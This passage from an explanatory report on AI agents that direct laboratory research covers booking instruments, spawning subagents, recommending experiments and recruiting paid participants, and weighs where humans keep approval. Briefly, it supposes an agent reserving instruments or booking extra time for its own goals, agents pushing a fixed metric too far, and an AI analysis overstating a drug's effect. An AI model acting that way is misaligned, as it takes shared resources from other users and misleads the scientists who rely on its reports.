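*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that work within a logical framework because such models often struggle with logical structure. The framework includes a fixed vocabulary and rules about which experiments are possible. It connects the agents to automated equipment for growing cells and measuring the small molecules inside them. Rules like these can keep an agent from proposing experiments that the equipment can't perform, without a person having to read every idea.

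King says that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. Wik doesn't say in the article how many hypotheses the laboratory tested, or whether people or the AI chose them. Who chose them matters because a system that writes a long list of hypotheses for people to choose from has much less authority over the laboratory than one that chooses its own tests.

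### Beam time at a synchrotron

The A-Lab and AutoDNA have their own equipment, but many scientists depend on machines that are too large and expensive for one research group. One example is the synchrotron, a ring in which electrons travel at very high speed and give off X-rays when magnets bend their path. The X-rays enter separate experimental stations, called beamlines, where scientists use them to study the structure of materials. The synchrotron at SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, has a ring about 768 feet (234 metres) around.

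Scientists usually apply for beam time by writing a proposal that explains what they want to measure and why they need the facility. Other scientists review the proposals, and the facility awards its limited hours to the stronger ones. Staff also check that the samples and planned work are safe. During its session, the visiting team decides how to divide its hours among samples and measurements within the approved experiment. A team that runs out of time has to ask the facility for more.

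A system called the AI X-ray scientist has worked on aligning single crystals at SLAC's synchrotron. After a team is awarded beam time, it must spend some of that time working out exactly how a crystal is positioned before studying it. This alignment has typically needed human expertise, according to the Texas Materials Institute, where the study's lead author works.

*An Agentic Artificially Intelligent X-ray Scientist* describes an agent that the team first tested on a virtual diffractometer, a simulation of the instrument that turns a crystal in an X-ray beam and records how it scatters the rays. The agent then used a real beamline, where it found several reference reflections (strong signals at particular angles) and used them to calculate the orientation matrix, a set of numbers relating the crystal's axes to the instrument's. The team used an existing language model without special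 training.

When a motor that positions samples behaved unexpectedly, the agent noticed and changed its approach. In Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), the physicist Arun Bansil says that people gave the agent "broad guidance" and it then did "its own thing". The agent showed useful independence during the session, but alignment is only preparation, and the agent did not choose the scientific question.

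Bansil points out that many light sources have more applicants than they have time for. An agent that aligns a crystal quickly leaves more of the session for collecting data, so a team could get more done without the facility granting it extra hours. Improving how an AI uses its allotted time is a safer way to get more research done than letting it compete for time that other people need.

### Choosing where to measure

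At NSLS-II, a synchrotron in New York State, AI agents also decided which data to collect. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. With high-level guidance from one scientist, the agents mapped thin films of tiny particles, looking for areas where the particles formed particular patterns.

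One agent operated the beamline, another analysed the X-ray patterns, and a third set up the software that chose where to measure next. The software used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the signal at each unmeasured position and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One common way to choose the next position, called an upper confidence bound, gives every position *x* a score:

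$$a(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The software measures the position *x* with the highest score, μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where μ(*x*) is the predicted signal, σ(*x*) is its uncertainty, and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one position has a predicted signal of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With κ at 1, the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, so the software measures the first. With κ at 2, they are 0.90 and 1.00, so it measures the second. Raising κ therefore shifts beam time from positions with a high predicted signal to positions where the prediction is uncertain.

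The scientist could ask the agents to find the strongest signal or to trace the boundary of a region, and the team changed the scoring rule to match the goal. As in PrimeScientist, people can inspect the formula that divides up the resource. The agents could use the session in different ways, but they could not extend it under this arrangement.

Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and used an AI pipeline to work out who had contributed to each decision. Human annotators and models from another company checked samples of its output. About half the decisions used input from another participant (the scientist or another agent), and between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. These figures don't measure how well the agents would have worked without a scientist. The message records let people trace a bad decision after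 a session, which a list of instrument commands would not.

### The Genesis Mission and national laboratories

In November 2025, a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and tools for automated experiments. The platform is to include AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows. The order also requires a review of robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction.

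The order makes the Secretary responsible for the platform and requires procedures for vetting and authorising its users. It doesn't treat AI agents as separate users or entitle them to instrument time. An agent could therefore play a large part in an experiment at a national laboratory, but its access would still depend on a person or institution that the department had approved.

Sisson reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is building a supercomputer called Doudna with Dell and Nvidia, partly to link AI tools, scientific instruments and data across the Department of Energy. At one beamline of the laboratory's synchrotron, people and an AI agent already use the same control system, and measurements must follow validated templates. A shared system lets a facility apply the same technical limits to people and AI agents.

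### The Model Hardware Standard

Most laboratory machines can't communicate with each other, so specialists may spend weeks or months connecting them. Anthropic developed the Model Hardware Standard, initially with the Janelia research campus in Virginia, to give AI agents a common way to operate these machines. It works with AI models from any company. Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect machines to hours or minutes. It is in a limited preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers, and Anthropic plans to make it open source.

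The main part is a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. It offers simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, and lets agents find the device over a network. The owner describes the machine in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver enforces.

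In an early test at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible software. The researchers ran their drug-dose experiments about three times faster than before. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restored a laser to its correct frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. These are selected examples from Anthropic's partners, and they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary laboratories.

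The models still have trouble with physical problems. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to tell Claude that the errors in one experiment came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. Claude also has no information about hazards missing from both its sensor data and the reference file, so it could be serious if the owner forgets to record a limit.

The standard also makes step-by-step approval harder. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the result through a camera, then wrote a script that did the alignment with a single command. A person can review such a script before it runs, but can't realistically approve each movement as it runs. Checking the code and setting firm limits in the driver would be more practical.

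Until now, most software has been unable to use laboratory instruments because connecting them takes so much work. When any agent on the network can find and operate an instrument, the laboratory needs to decide which agents may use it, when, and for what. Anthropic's announcement covers how agents operate instruments, but not how laboratories should book them or divide their time among users.

### Control over the booking

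AutoDNA's agents can make some of those decisions, because they schedule instruments for several users. In a test with three simultaneous requests, one experiment needed a heater that another was already using. The Hardware Executor reported the conflict, and the Program Developer rewrote the procedure to use a thermal cycler instead. This saved 168.8 minutes compared with running the requests one after another. In a separate test, the Hardware Executor combined two similar procedures for a single user and cut the time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7.

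This is real authority to allocate a shared resource, but the three-user test didn't include the hardest decision, because another machine could do the same job. If two users need the only suitable instrument, a scheduler has to choose whose research waits. Wu and colleagues don't give a rule for such cases, which are normal at an oversubscribed synchrotron. There, the facility relies on human reviewers to judge which experiments deserve the time.

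AutoDNA separates planning from scheduling. The agent that writes the code assumes the instruments are available, and the Hardware Executor decides when the code runs. If one agent both pursued a research goal and scheduled the instruments, it would have a reason to reserve them early or book more time than it needed, in case an experiment failed.

The Toronto system uses a simpler rule, a first-come, first-served queue of limited size, so the agent can't move its own work ahead of anyone else's. Users can gain an advantage by submitting more jobs, but a cap on injections limits how far an agent can do this. The rule makes no allowance for urgent or unusually important experiments, so a laboratory that uses it still needs a person who can change the order.

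## Authority over collaborators: AI teams, laboratory staff and contractors

A principal investigator who needs help can give a student another experiment, recruit a new researcher or pay an outside company. An AI research director can also start more AI agents. These acts differ in what they require and who has to agree, though people sometimes call all of them "hiring". Creating an agent uses compute. Assigning work to a laboratory's technician uses time the laboratory already pays for. Engaging or dismissing someone starts or ends a legal relationship.

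An AI system can have authority over AI teams, laboratory staff or contractors without having authority over the other two groups. Many research systems already create AI agents, and a few propose experiments that laboratory staff then carry out. Humans have so far kept control of contracts with people.

### The Virtual Lab

In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues described the Virtual Lab in *Nature*, a team of language-model agents in which one acts as principal investigator. Its task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that could bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

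The human researcher described the project, and the PI agent chose the specialists it wanted: an immunologist, a machine learning specialist and a computational biologist. Creating a specialist meant writing a short description of its expertise, goal and role, which then served as instructions for the same language model. Another agent acted as a scientific critic. A team meeting went as follows:

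1. The PI agent gives its first thoughts on the topic and asks the team questions.
2. Each specialist replies, after reading everything said so far.
3. The critic points out errors and gaps.
4. The PI agent combines the replies and asks follow-up questions. After the last round, it writes a summary with the team's decision.

For narrower jobs, such as writing a piece of code, a single agent worked with the critic.

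*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, describes the design process the agents built. They started from four known nanobodies and used a protein language model to evaluate possible mutations. Other programs then predicted how each mutant would attach to the virus and refined the predicted structure. A weighted score combined the results, and the team produced 92 designs.

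People made and tested the nanobodies. Bacteria produced the proteins in large amounts, a step at which many designed proteins fail. A mutant of the nanobody Nb21 gained the ability to bind to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants, and a mutant of Ty1 gained the ability to bind to JN.1. These results are useful, but a nanobody that binds in a laboratory test needs much more testing before it could become a treatment.

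The human researcher supplied the problem, a topic for each meeting, high-level feedback and access to a working laboratory. The PI agent had full authority over who was on its team but none over the people who tested the designs. Its authority over the team also had limited value, because an "immunologist" running on the same model as the PI agent knows no immunology that the PI agent lacks. Adding a specialist means another attempt at the problem from a different starting point, with more compute spent on it.

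### What another agent costs

Adding an agent to a meeting costs more than that agent's own contributions, because everyone else has to read them. Suppose *n* agents speak once in each of *r* rounds, each contribution is *L* tokens long, and every speaker reads all the earlier ones. The meeting has *N* = *nr* contributions, and the agents together read

$$L\,\big(0+1+2+\dots+(N-1)\big)=\frac{L\,N(N-1)}{2}$$

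tokens. With five agents and three rounds, this is 105*L*. With ten agents it is 435*L*, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading. Agents that work separately and exchange short reports avoid most of this cost.

An extra agent can still be worth the money. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for psychology research in which coordinating agents can create subagents whenever they need help. The system took an average of 17 hours and about $114 to complete a study, excluding payments to participants. When the researchers removed the reviewing agents from methods design, data analysis or writing, one of three runs failed completely in each case. Three runs per stage is a very small sample, but a failed run wastes everything spent on it, so a reviewing agent can pay for itself by preventing a few failures.

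Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses, has a supervisor agent that divides compute among specialised worker agents. The workers generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and try to improve the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that hypotheses produced later in a run, after more computation, received higher ratings, with no sign of the improvement levelling off.

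However, those ratings came from the system's own tournaments. Human experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, but the experts' preference was slight, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5. More agents and compute clearly produced hypotheses that the system rated more highly, but the evidence that experts would value them more is much weaker.

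The authority that comes with creating agents depends on how their budgets are set. If all the agents share a fixed budget, a new one only divides it further, so the director has authority only to allocate compute. If each new agent comes with its own budget, the director can enlarge the total by creating more agents. A limit should therefore cover the whole team's spending, as Nexus's limit does in Scientist World. Wehr and colleagues' system also has fixed recursion limits, which stop agents from calling on further agents indefinitely.

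### The Supervisor in Station

A PI usually both chooses the direction of research and makes sure people follow it. Station, a virtual research environment, separates these two jobs. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes tests of Station on questions about how neural networks work. Such questions have no agreed score, so an agent has to judge its own progress and may drift towards whatever is easiest to study.

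A Station run begins with six agents, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. In each "tick", every agent receives an update and responds once. The agents choose their own research directions, ask a coding assistant to run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers in a shared archive. Each agent must leave within 150 ticks, and the software replaces it with another that runs on the same model. Agents cannot enlarge the team or choose their colleagues, though a departing agent can write the role description for its successor.

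When a GPT agent publishes a paper and there is no Supervisor, the software gives that agent the role. From then on it can't run experiments or publish. The other agents send it proposals promising to pursue a direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor meets regularly with each of them by mail, rejects nearly all requests to change direction early, and tells agents that stray from their proposals to stop. Its instructions forbid it to suggest research questions and state that it is not "a principal investigator, a research director, or a coding assistant".

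The designers also require each agent to review its own work every 50 ticks from the point of view of an outside human expert. The review uses GPT-5.5, whatever model the agent normally runs on. People wrote the review prompts, some of which call for new ideas or a 60-tick plan. The review can therefore steer the research, which the Supervisor may not do.

The team tested the system on the main questions from three recent papers, withholding the findings. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries and counted how many of these the agents found and supported with evidence. They compared the system with the second version of The AI Scientist and a version of OpenAI's Codex in which a root agent delegates work to subagents.

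| System | Discoveries recovered, average | Output tokens per run, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 62.7% | 5.8 to 11.0 |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 61.2% | 2.5 to 4.0 |
| Codex with subagents | 15.4% | 1.8 to 4.3 |
| The AI Scientist, three different models | 14.4% to 20.6% | 5.3 to 60.7 |

Each comparison system ran experiments for at least as long as Station's average on the same task. The AI Scientist also usually wrote more text than Station, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain its lower score. The systems also differed in their models and in how they organised the work, so the study does not claim that letting agents choose their own directions caused the improvement.

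The effect of supervision is also hard to isolate. On one of the three tasks, removing both the Supervisor and the periodic reviews lowered the score from 75.8% to 57.9% and shortened the average project from 67 ticks to 55.5. Nobody tested the Supervisor on its own, so either the Supervisor or the reviews could account for most of the difference.

Station had found nearly everything by tick 100. When six agents ran for another 200 ticks, the output tokens on each task more than doubled, while the average score rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The test could count only findings that were in the withheld papers, and the agents may have found other interesting things later. Even so, a director free to keep its team running indefinitely would have used a lot of compute for little measurable gain.

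Holding agents to their plans wastes time when the plans are poor. An author of one of the withheld papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused too much on minor details. A 60-tick commitment to such a proposal uses a fifth of a run. The Supervisor should generally approve a first proposal if it is relevant and complete, and has no authority to replace a dull idea with a better one. A human scientist could read the proposals before the commitment began and remove the weakest, spending a few minutes on each, and would not need to supervise the agents afterwards.

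People also chose the questions and supplied the trained models and other materials. Within those limits, the agents made at least one discovery that appears to be new. In subliminal learning, one language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. The agents found that a transfer that had failed could succeed if the training changed only the second model's earlier layers. The team repeated the experiment with four other animals and got the same pattern.

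### Experiments that Robin and Co-Scientist proposed

Agents can't handle cells or liquids without equipment, so an AI research director in biology often depends on laboratory staff. Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, and Google's Co-Scientist both rely on them. *Nature* published the papers on both systems on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). Both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be involved.

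| Problem | What the AI proposed | What people agreed to test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin: eye disease, round 1 | a laboratory test and 30 drugs | the five drugs Robin ranked highest | Y-27632 helped retinal cells clear waste |
| Robin: follow-up | measuring gene activity in treated cells | the proposed experiment | activity of the gene *ABCA1* tripled |
| Robin: eye disease, round 2 | a new set of drugs | ten of them | ripasudil worked better than Y-27632 |
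| Co-Scientist: leukaemia | 30 drugs | five that oncologists chose | three inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | a ranked list | the top three after expert review | one, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia, combinations | combinations of two or three drugs | seven combinations | mostly reinforced each other in one cell line, mixed results in another |
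| Co-Scientist: liver scarring | targets for treatment, and drugs that act on them | three targets that experts chose | two drugs reduced scarring in miniature liver tissue |

### Robin and the retinal cells

Robin started with only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease, according to *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the system. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and digest material. A layer of cells behind the retina uses this process to clear away worn-out material, and it works less well in people with the disease.

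After reading about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve phagocytosis. Staff tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent pieces of light-sensing cells, but staff used beads that glow inside a cell because those were available. They could make this substitution without asking Robin. Robin doesn't write protocols precise enough to follow step by step, so staff had to work out how to do each experiment.

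Staff uploaded the results, and Robin's data analysis agent, Finch, processed them. Robin then recommended RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find out how Y-27632 affected the cells. The scientists agreed and ran it. In the next round of drug tests, the best candidate was ripasudil, which Japan has already approved for glaucoma.

Robin had no formal authority over anyone in this project, but it had considerable influence over how the laboratory spent its time. People could refuse its recommendations, although in the first round they accepted the top of its ranking, and they ran the follow-up it proposed. They also decided when to stop, since the cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

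This influence makes errors in Robin's analysis more important, because Robin uses its reading of one round to propose the next. Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which measurements come from healthy single cells, and reasonable people can make different choices. Both analyses show that the drug had an effect, but a laboratory deciding how much more staff time to give ripasudil might take the larger increase much more seriously. It would be sensible for a person to check the analysis before agreeing to the next round.

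The published paper makes more modest claims than the preprint, which announced "a novel treatment". The *Nature* abstract refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)*, 2026). *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the published work includes tests in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. Such tests give stronger evidence than results in a long-lived laboratory cell line, but nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients with this disease.

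*Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports the team's estimate that Robin cut the preparation for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. Faster preparation puts more pressure on the staff who do the experiments. If a system can propose 30 drugs in an afternoon and the laboratory can test five in a week, deciding which five to test becomes the most important choice in the project.

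### Co-Scientist and the oncologists

Google's team left more of that choice to people. Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and the team gave oncologists the system's top 30 candidates. Rather than simply take the first five, the oncologists favoured drugs that act on several of the processes involved in relapse and treatment resistance, and looked for earlier evidence that each drug was relevant.

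Three of the five drugs that the oncologists picked worked in leukaemia cells: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Because the laboratory tested only those five, the result reflects both Co-Scientist's suggestions and the oncologists' judgement. Testing five of the remaining 25, chosen at random, would have helped to show how much the human selection added. Binimetinib had limited success in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments, so Co-Scientist suggested it for patients who have not yet had treatment.

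The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback while it searched. Experts reviewed the list and chose the top three, of which only KIRA6 worked well. Gottweis and colleagues measured its IC50, the concentration that inhibits cells by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect. The IC50 was 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and 180 nanomolar in a line of non-cancerous cells, an 18-fold difference. In two of the other three leukaemia lines it was 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was weaker against those lines than against the non-cancerous cells. KIRA6 may be useful for one type of leukaemia, but the 18-fold figure alone overstates its wider promise.

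For liver scarring, experts again picked three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test. One of the two drugs that worked, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

The two systems produced useful results with similar resources. Neither could give orders to technicians, and both needed a scientist to agree that an experiment was worth doing. This took a few hours of the scientists' time, while the experiments take days or weeks. The review is worth that time because it lets scientists turn down bad ideas.

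### Paying people to take part in research

Wehr and colleagues' psychology system came closer to recruiting people. It planned a study of visual memory and mental rotation and worked out that it needed 288 participants. It also set entry requirements, such as age and eyesight, and wrote code that created a draft of the study on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit and pay participants.

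People had already obtained ethics approval and specified which psychological tasks the system could use. They also checked the draft and published it by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants while the study ran. Payments to participants totaled about $4,500, or roughly $16 each. The total was about 40 times the cost of running the AI system for one study.

The team chose to add an approval gate as the final step. The software could have launched the study with one more request to Prolific, which would have committed the team to paying 288 people, a sample size the AI system had also chosen. An AI that can launch a study on a recruitment website can spend money and take up people's time without signing a conventional contract. A laboratory that wants to keep this authority should withhold from the AI the credentials needed to launch a study.

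The system planned two further studies and calculated that they needed 120 and 566 participants. Both reused the data from the first study, in which 277 people had given usable answers, so the third study had about half the participants it called for. It found almost no relationship between the precision of people's visual memory and their spatial reasoning, but a sample of 277 is more likely than one of 566 to miss a weak relationship. Recruiting 566 people at the same rate would have cost around $8,800. Reusing data was a reasonable way to save money, and shows how a budget that people control can limit the quality of an AI system's research.

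The online study is only a partial model for hiring a scientist or technician, because its participants are not employees. They take part once, for less than a day, and can leave when they like (ten of the 288 did not finish). A scientist or technician expects continuing work and has far more legal protection.

### Contract research organisations and freelancers

A contract research organisation carries out experiments or trials for paying clients. Clients get scientific labour without employing anyone, because the organisation employs the staff and decides who does each job. For example, a client whose own staff had no time could use one to make the enzymes that GPT-5 specified.

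An AI system can do much of the work of commissioning a contractor, including writing the specification, comparing quotations, answering technical questions and checking the data that come back. It can't be a party to the contract because it isn't a legal person, so the university, company or individual it acts for has to sign and is responsible for paying. Software can sometimes complete the transaction, however. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts that electronic agents help to form, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. An AI system with a purchasing account might therefore commit its owner to a bill the owner had never seen.

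There is no well-documented research case in which an AI chose a contract research organisation or freelancer and committed money without a person's agreement. The Prolific study is the closest, but a person launched it. Proposals to let agents bid for laboratory services would give them more authority than any system described here has.

Lacking the authority to sign contracts is a limited handicap for an AI research director, because many human PIs lack it too. At many universities, the PI chooses the supplier and explains why the work is necessary, and an administrator checks the terms and signs for the university. An AI that could only prepare the paperwork would be in a similar position. The main difference is that a human PI is accountable for the choice of supplier.

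The law may treat a freelancer as an employee, with rights to benefits and notice, depending on how much control the client has over the work. An AI system that gave a freelancer detailed daily instructions could therefore turn them into an employee without anyone at the laboratory intending it. A person should set the terms of the relationship, even if the AI supplies the scientific instructions.

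### Employment law on recruitment, tasks and dismissal

The EU AI Act classifies several workplace uses of AI as high-risk, including recruiting and selecting staff, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits. The Act allows these uses but requires, among other things, effective human oversight, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027.

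Robin's request for a test of 30 drugs probably wouldn't meet the condition on task allocation, because it didn't specify who should do the work. A system that tracked technicians' error rates and gave the most delicate experiments to those with the lowest rates probably would. Such a system might produce better data, but it would also be evaluating people, and its mistakes could affect their careers.

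The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It is uncertain how far this exemption would cover an AI system that directed research and also managed employees. A laboratory would be unwise to assume that such a system is exempt from employment rules because the employees are scientists.

In September 2026, California adopted a law against relying on AI alone to fire workers. Such a rule still lets an AI system recommend a dismissal, so its value depends on whether the person who decides examines the evidence or simply accepts the recommendation.

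### Recommending a hire without the power to contract

In their research so far, AI systems have needed only the authority to make recommendations and assign work. The Virtual Lab, Robin and Co-Scientist all reached experimental results although none of them could hire or fire anyone. But each could use a laboratory that already had the right people and equipment. An AI director starting a project in a new field might need a skill that nobody on the staff has, and progress would then depend on how quickly a person acted on its recommendation.

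That delay matters, but the laboratory can reduce it without giving the AI the power to sign contracts. It could agree terms in advance with a few contract research organisations, list the services the AI may request, and have a person approve each order within a day. The AI would still choose the experiment, and the person would mainly check the price, safety and whether the request made sense for the project.

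Assigning tasks to existing staff needs fewer formalities, but it also needs limits. A technician must be able to refuse an experiment that looks unsafe, or point out that it can't work. This is harder if the AI system that assigns the work also evaluates the technician's performance or recommends who should lose their job. It would be better if that system had no say over pay, promotion or dismissal.

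The Ginkgo project illustrates why people should keep control of decisions, especially about dismissing staff. An AI director that saw only the inconsistent data from the early plates might reasonably have blamed careless technicians, but much of the problem came from the stock solutions.

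## Which planning decisions scientists can keep

A laboratory that keeps hiring, purchasing and instrument bookings in human hands can still leave the planning of the research to an AI system, or share it. Planning involves at least six decisions. For a chemist studying why a battery wears out, they are:

- *the question*: what makes this battery lose capacity
- *the measure of success*: for example, predicting the capacity after 500 charges to within 5%
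- *the method*: taking cells apart, scanning them or simulating them
- *the next experiment*: which cell to test tomorrow, and how
- *when to stop*: when to give up on an explanation or end the project
- *what to claim*: which conclusions the results support, and how firmly.

A principal investigator could keep any of these decisions and delegate the rest. To find out whether a person adds value by keeping one, researchers would have to run the same project twice, once with a person making that decision and once with the AI making it. Hardly anyone has done this. Most of the evidence comes from projects in which an AI system made several of the decisions and people judged the result.

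### The question and the measure of success

People have usually kept at least some say in which questions to study. According to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Sakana AI's researchers picked three promising ideas from 40 that their system had generated. It is hard to tell how much their selection helped without results for the other 37.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where GPT-5.6 generated research proposals and a GPT-6 agent, acting as principal investigator, chose the research question. People built the apparatus, described what it could do, and checked preset limits on voltage and power. The project shows that an AI can choose a question that suits the available equipment, though an experienced physicist might have chosen a better one.

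Anthropic says that choosing which problems matter is one of the things people still do better than Claude, but this is the company's judgement, not a measurement. The closest thing to a controlled test is Anthropic's August experiment, in which starting ideas written by people didn't improve the agents' results. But people had already chosen the problems, so the experiment didn't test that skill.

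Scientists have a stronger case for keeping the choice of how success is measured, because agents are so effective at pursuing whatever measure they get. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, but the gap between Mythos Preview and the person is very large.

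In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) similarly conclude that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion fixed in advance. This makes a badly chosen criterion more harmful, since an agent can get much further in the wrong direction before anyone notices.

### Steering DiscoveryAgent between rounds

A scientist can also leave the details to an AI and step in at intervals. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a system from Stanford University that works in rounds:

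1. One agent reads a summary of the findings so far and proposes hypotheses.
2. The scientist picks one, edits it or writes a different one. Before deciding, the scientist can question an audit agent, which has access to the full record of the work.
3. A director agent tests the hypothesis by sending tasks to other agents that write code, analyse data and search the literature. The scientist doesn't have to approve these tasks.
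4. The system adds the findings to its summary, and the next round begins.

The second step is called hypothesis steering. In autonomous mode, the system skips it and follows its own proposal.

In the first test, DiscoveryAgent worked autonomously to sort variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) into seven types, using about 40,000 records of their light. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each type, so that rare types counted as much as common ones. DiscoveryAgent's classifier scored 86.2%, compared with 85.1% for one from Kosmos, another AI scientist system, and 83.6% for one built on features experts designed by hand. The difference from Kosmos was small enough to be chance. No scientist steered the system, so the result isn't evidence that steering helps.

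The second test did compare steering with no steering. The task was to predict how mutations change a protein's function, and the score was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and measured rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. DiscoveryAgent's model reached a median of 0.551 across 217 sets of measurements with one experienced scientist steering, and 0.531 in autonomous mode. The steered model did better on 134 of the 217 sets. The two models ranked second and third among 113 methods.

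A statistical test indicates that the steered model is better than the autonomous one, but the comparison involves one scientist and one project in each mode. Another autonomous run might have scored 0.02 higher, and another scientist might have steered the system to a worse result. If the benefit is real, it probably came from the scientist guiding the system towards learning directly from the measured effects of mutations, whereas the autonomous version combined scores from existing models. Without the scientist, DiscoveryAgent did no better than an ordinary coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal and scored 0.530.

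Queen and colleagues also describe longer projects that experts steered, with no unsteered version for comparison. In one, an astronomer worked with the system for 16 rounds, during which it trained 190 versions of a model that estimates the distances to galaxies. In the early rounds, the astronomer repeatedly had to reconsider how to measure success. The two possible goals were picking out nearby galaxies and estimating each galaxy's distance, and progress on one did not always bring progress on the other. One of the two leading models was better at picking out nearby galaxies, but both had almost the same typical error in estimating those galaxies' distances.

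An economist used the system to study the cost of home insurance in Florida. The study was meant only to describe what had happened, but the system kept trying to work out causes, so the economist had to correct it between rounds. Limiting the study to description was a decision about what to claim, and the economist could make it early enough to change the later analyses.

### Claude's next step against a researcher's

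Anthropic has studied the choice of the next experiment more directly. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models then read only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

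Across these 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The models have probably improved, but it is unclear by how much, because with so few cases each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and in those cases the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

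In a real project, nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they are facing. Suppose a share *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong. If both percentages hold for the same model, its suggestion is better in this share of cases:

$$0.64\,q+0.20\,(1-q)$$

This is more than half only if *q* is above about 0.68, so following the model every time would help only an unusually bad researcher, one who took a detour in more than two-thirds of decisions.

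Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge also had to estimate how well it would have worked, and a Claude judge may favour reasoning that resembles its own. The results are a good reason to ask a model for a second opinion before an expensive experiment, but not to let it decide alone.

### Two unpublished research questions

Choosing one good step is easier than judging a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was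 built for.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach, and helped to set budgets that would allow a serious attempt. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had:

- six days, including a one-day extension
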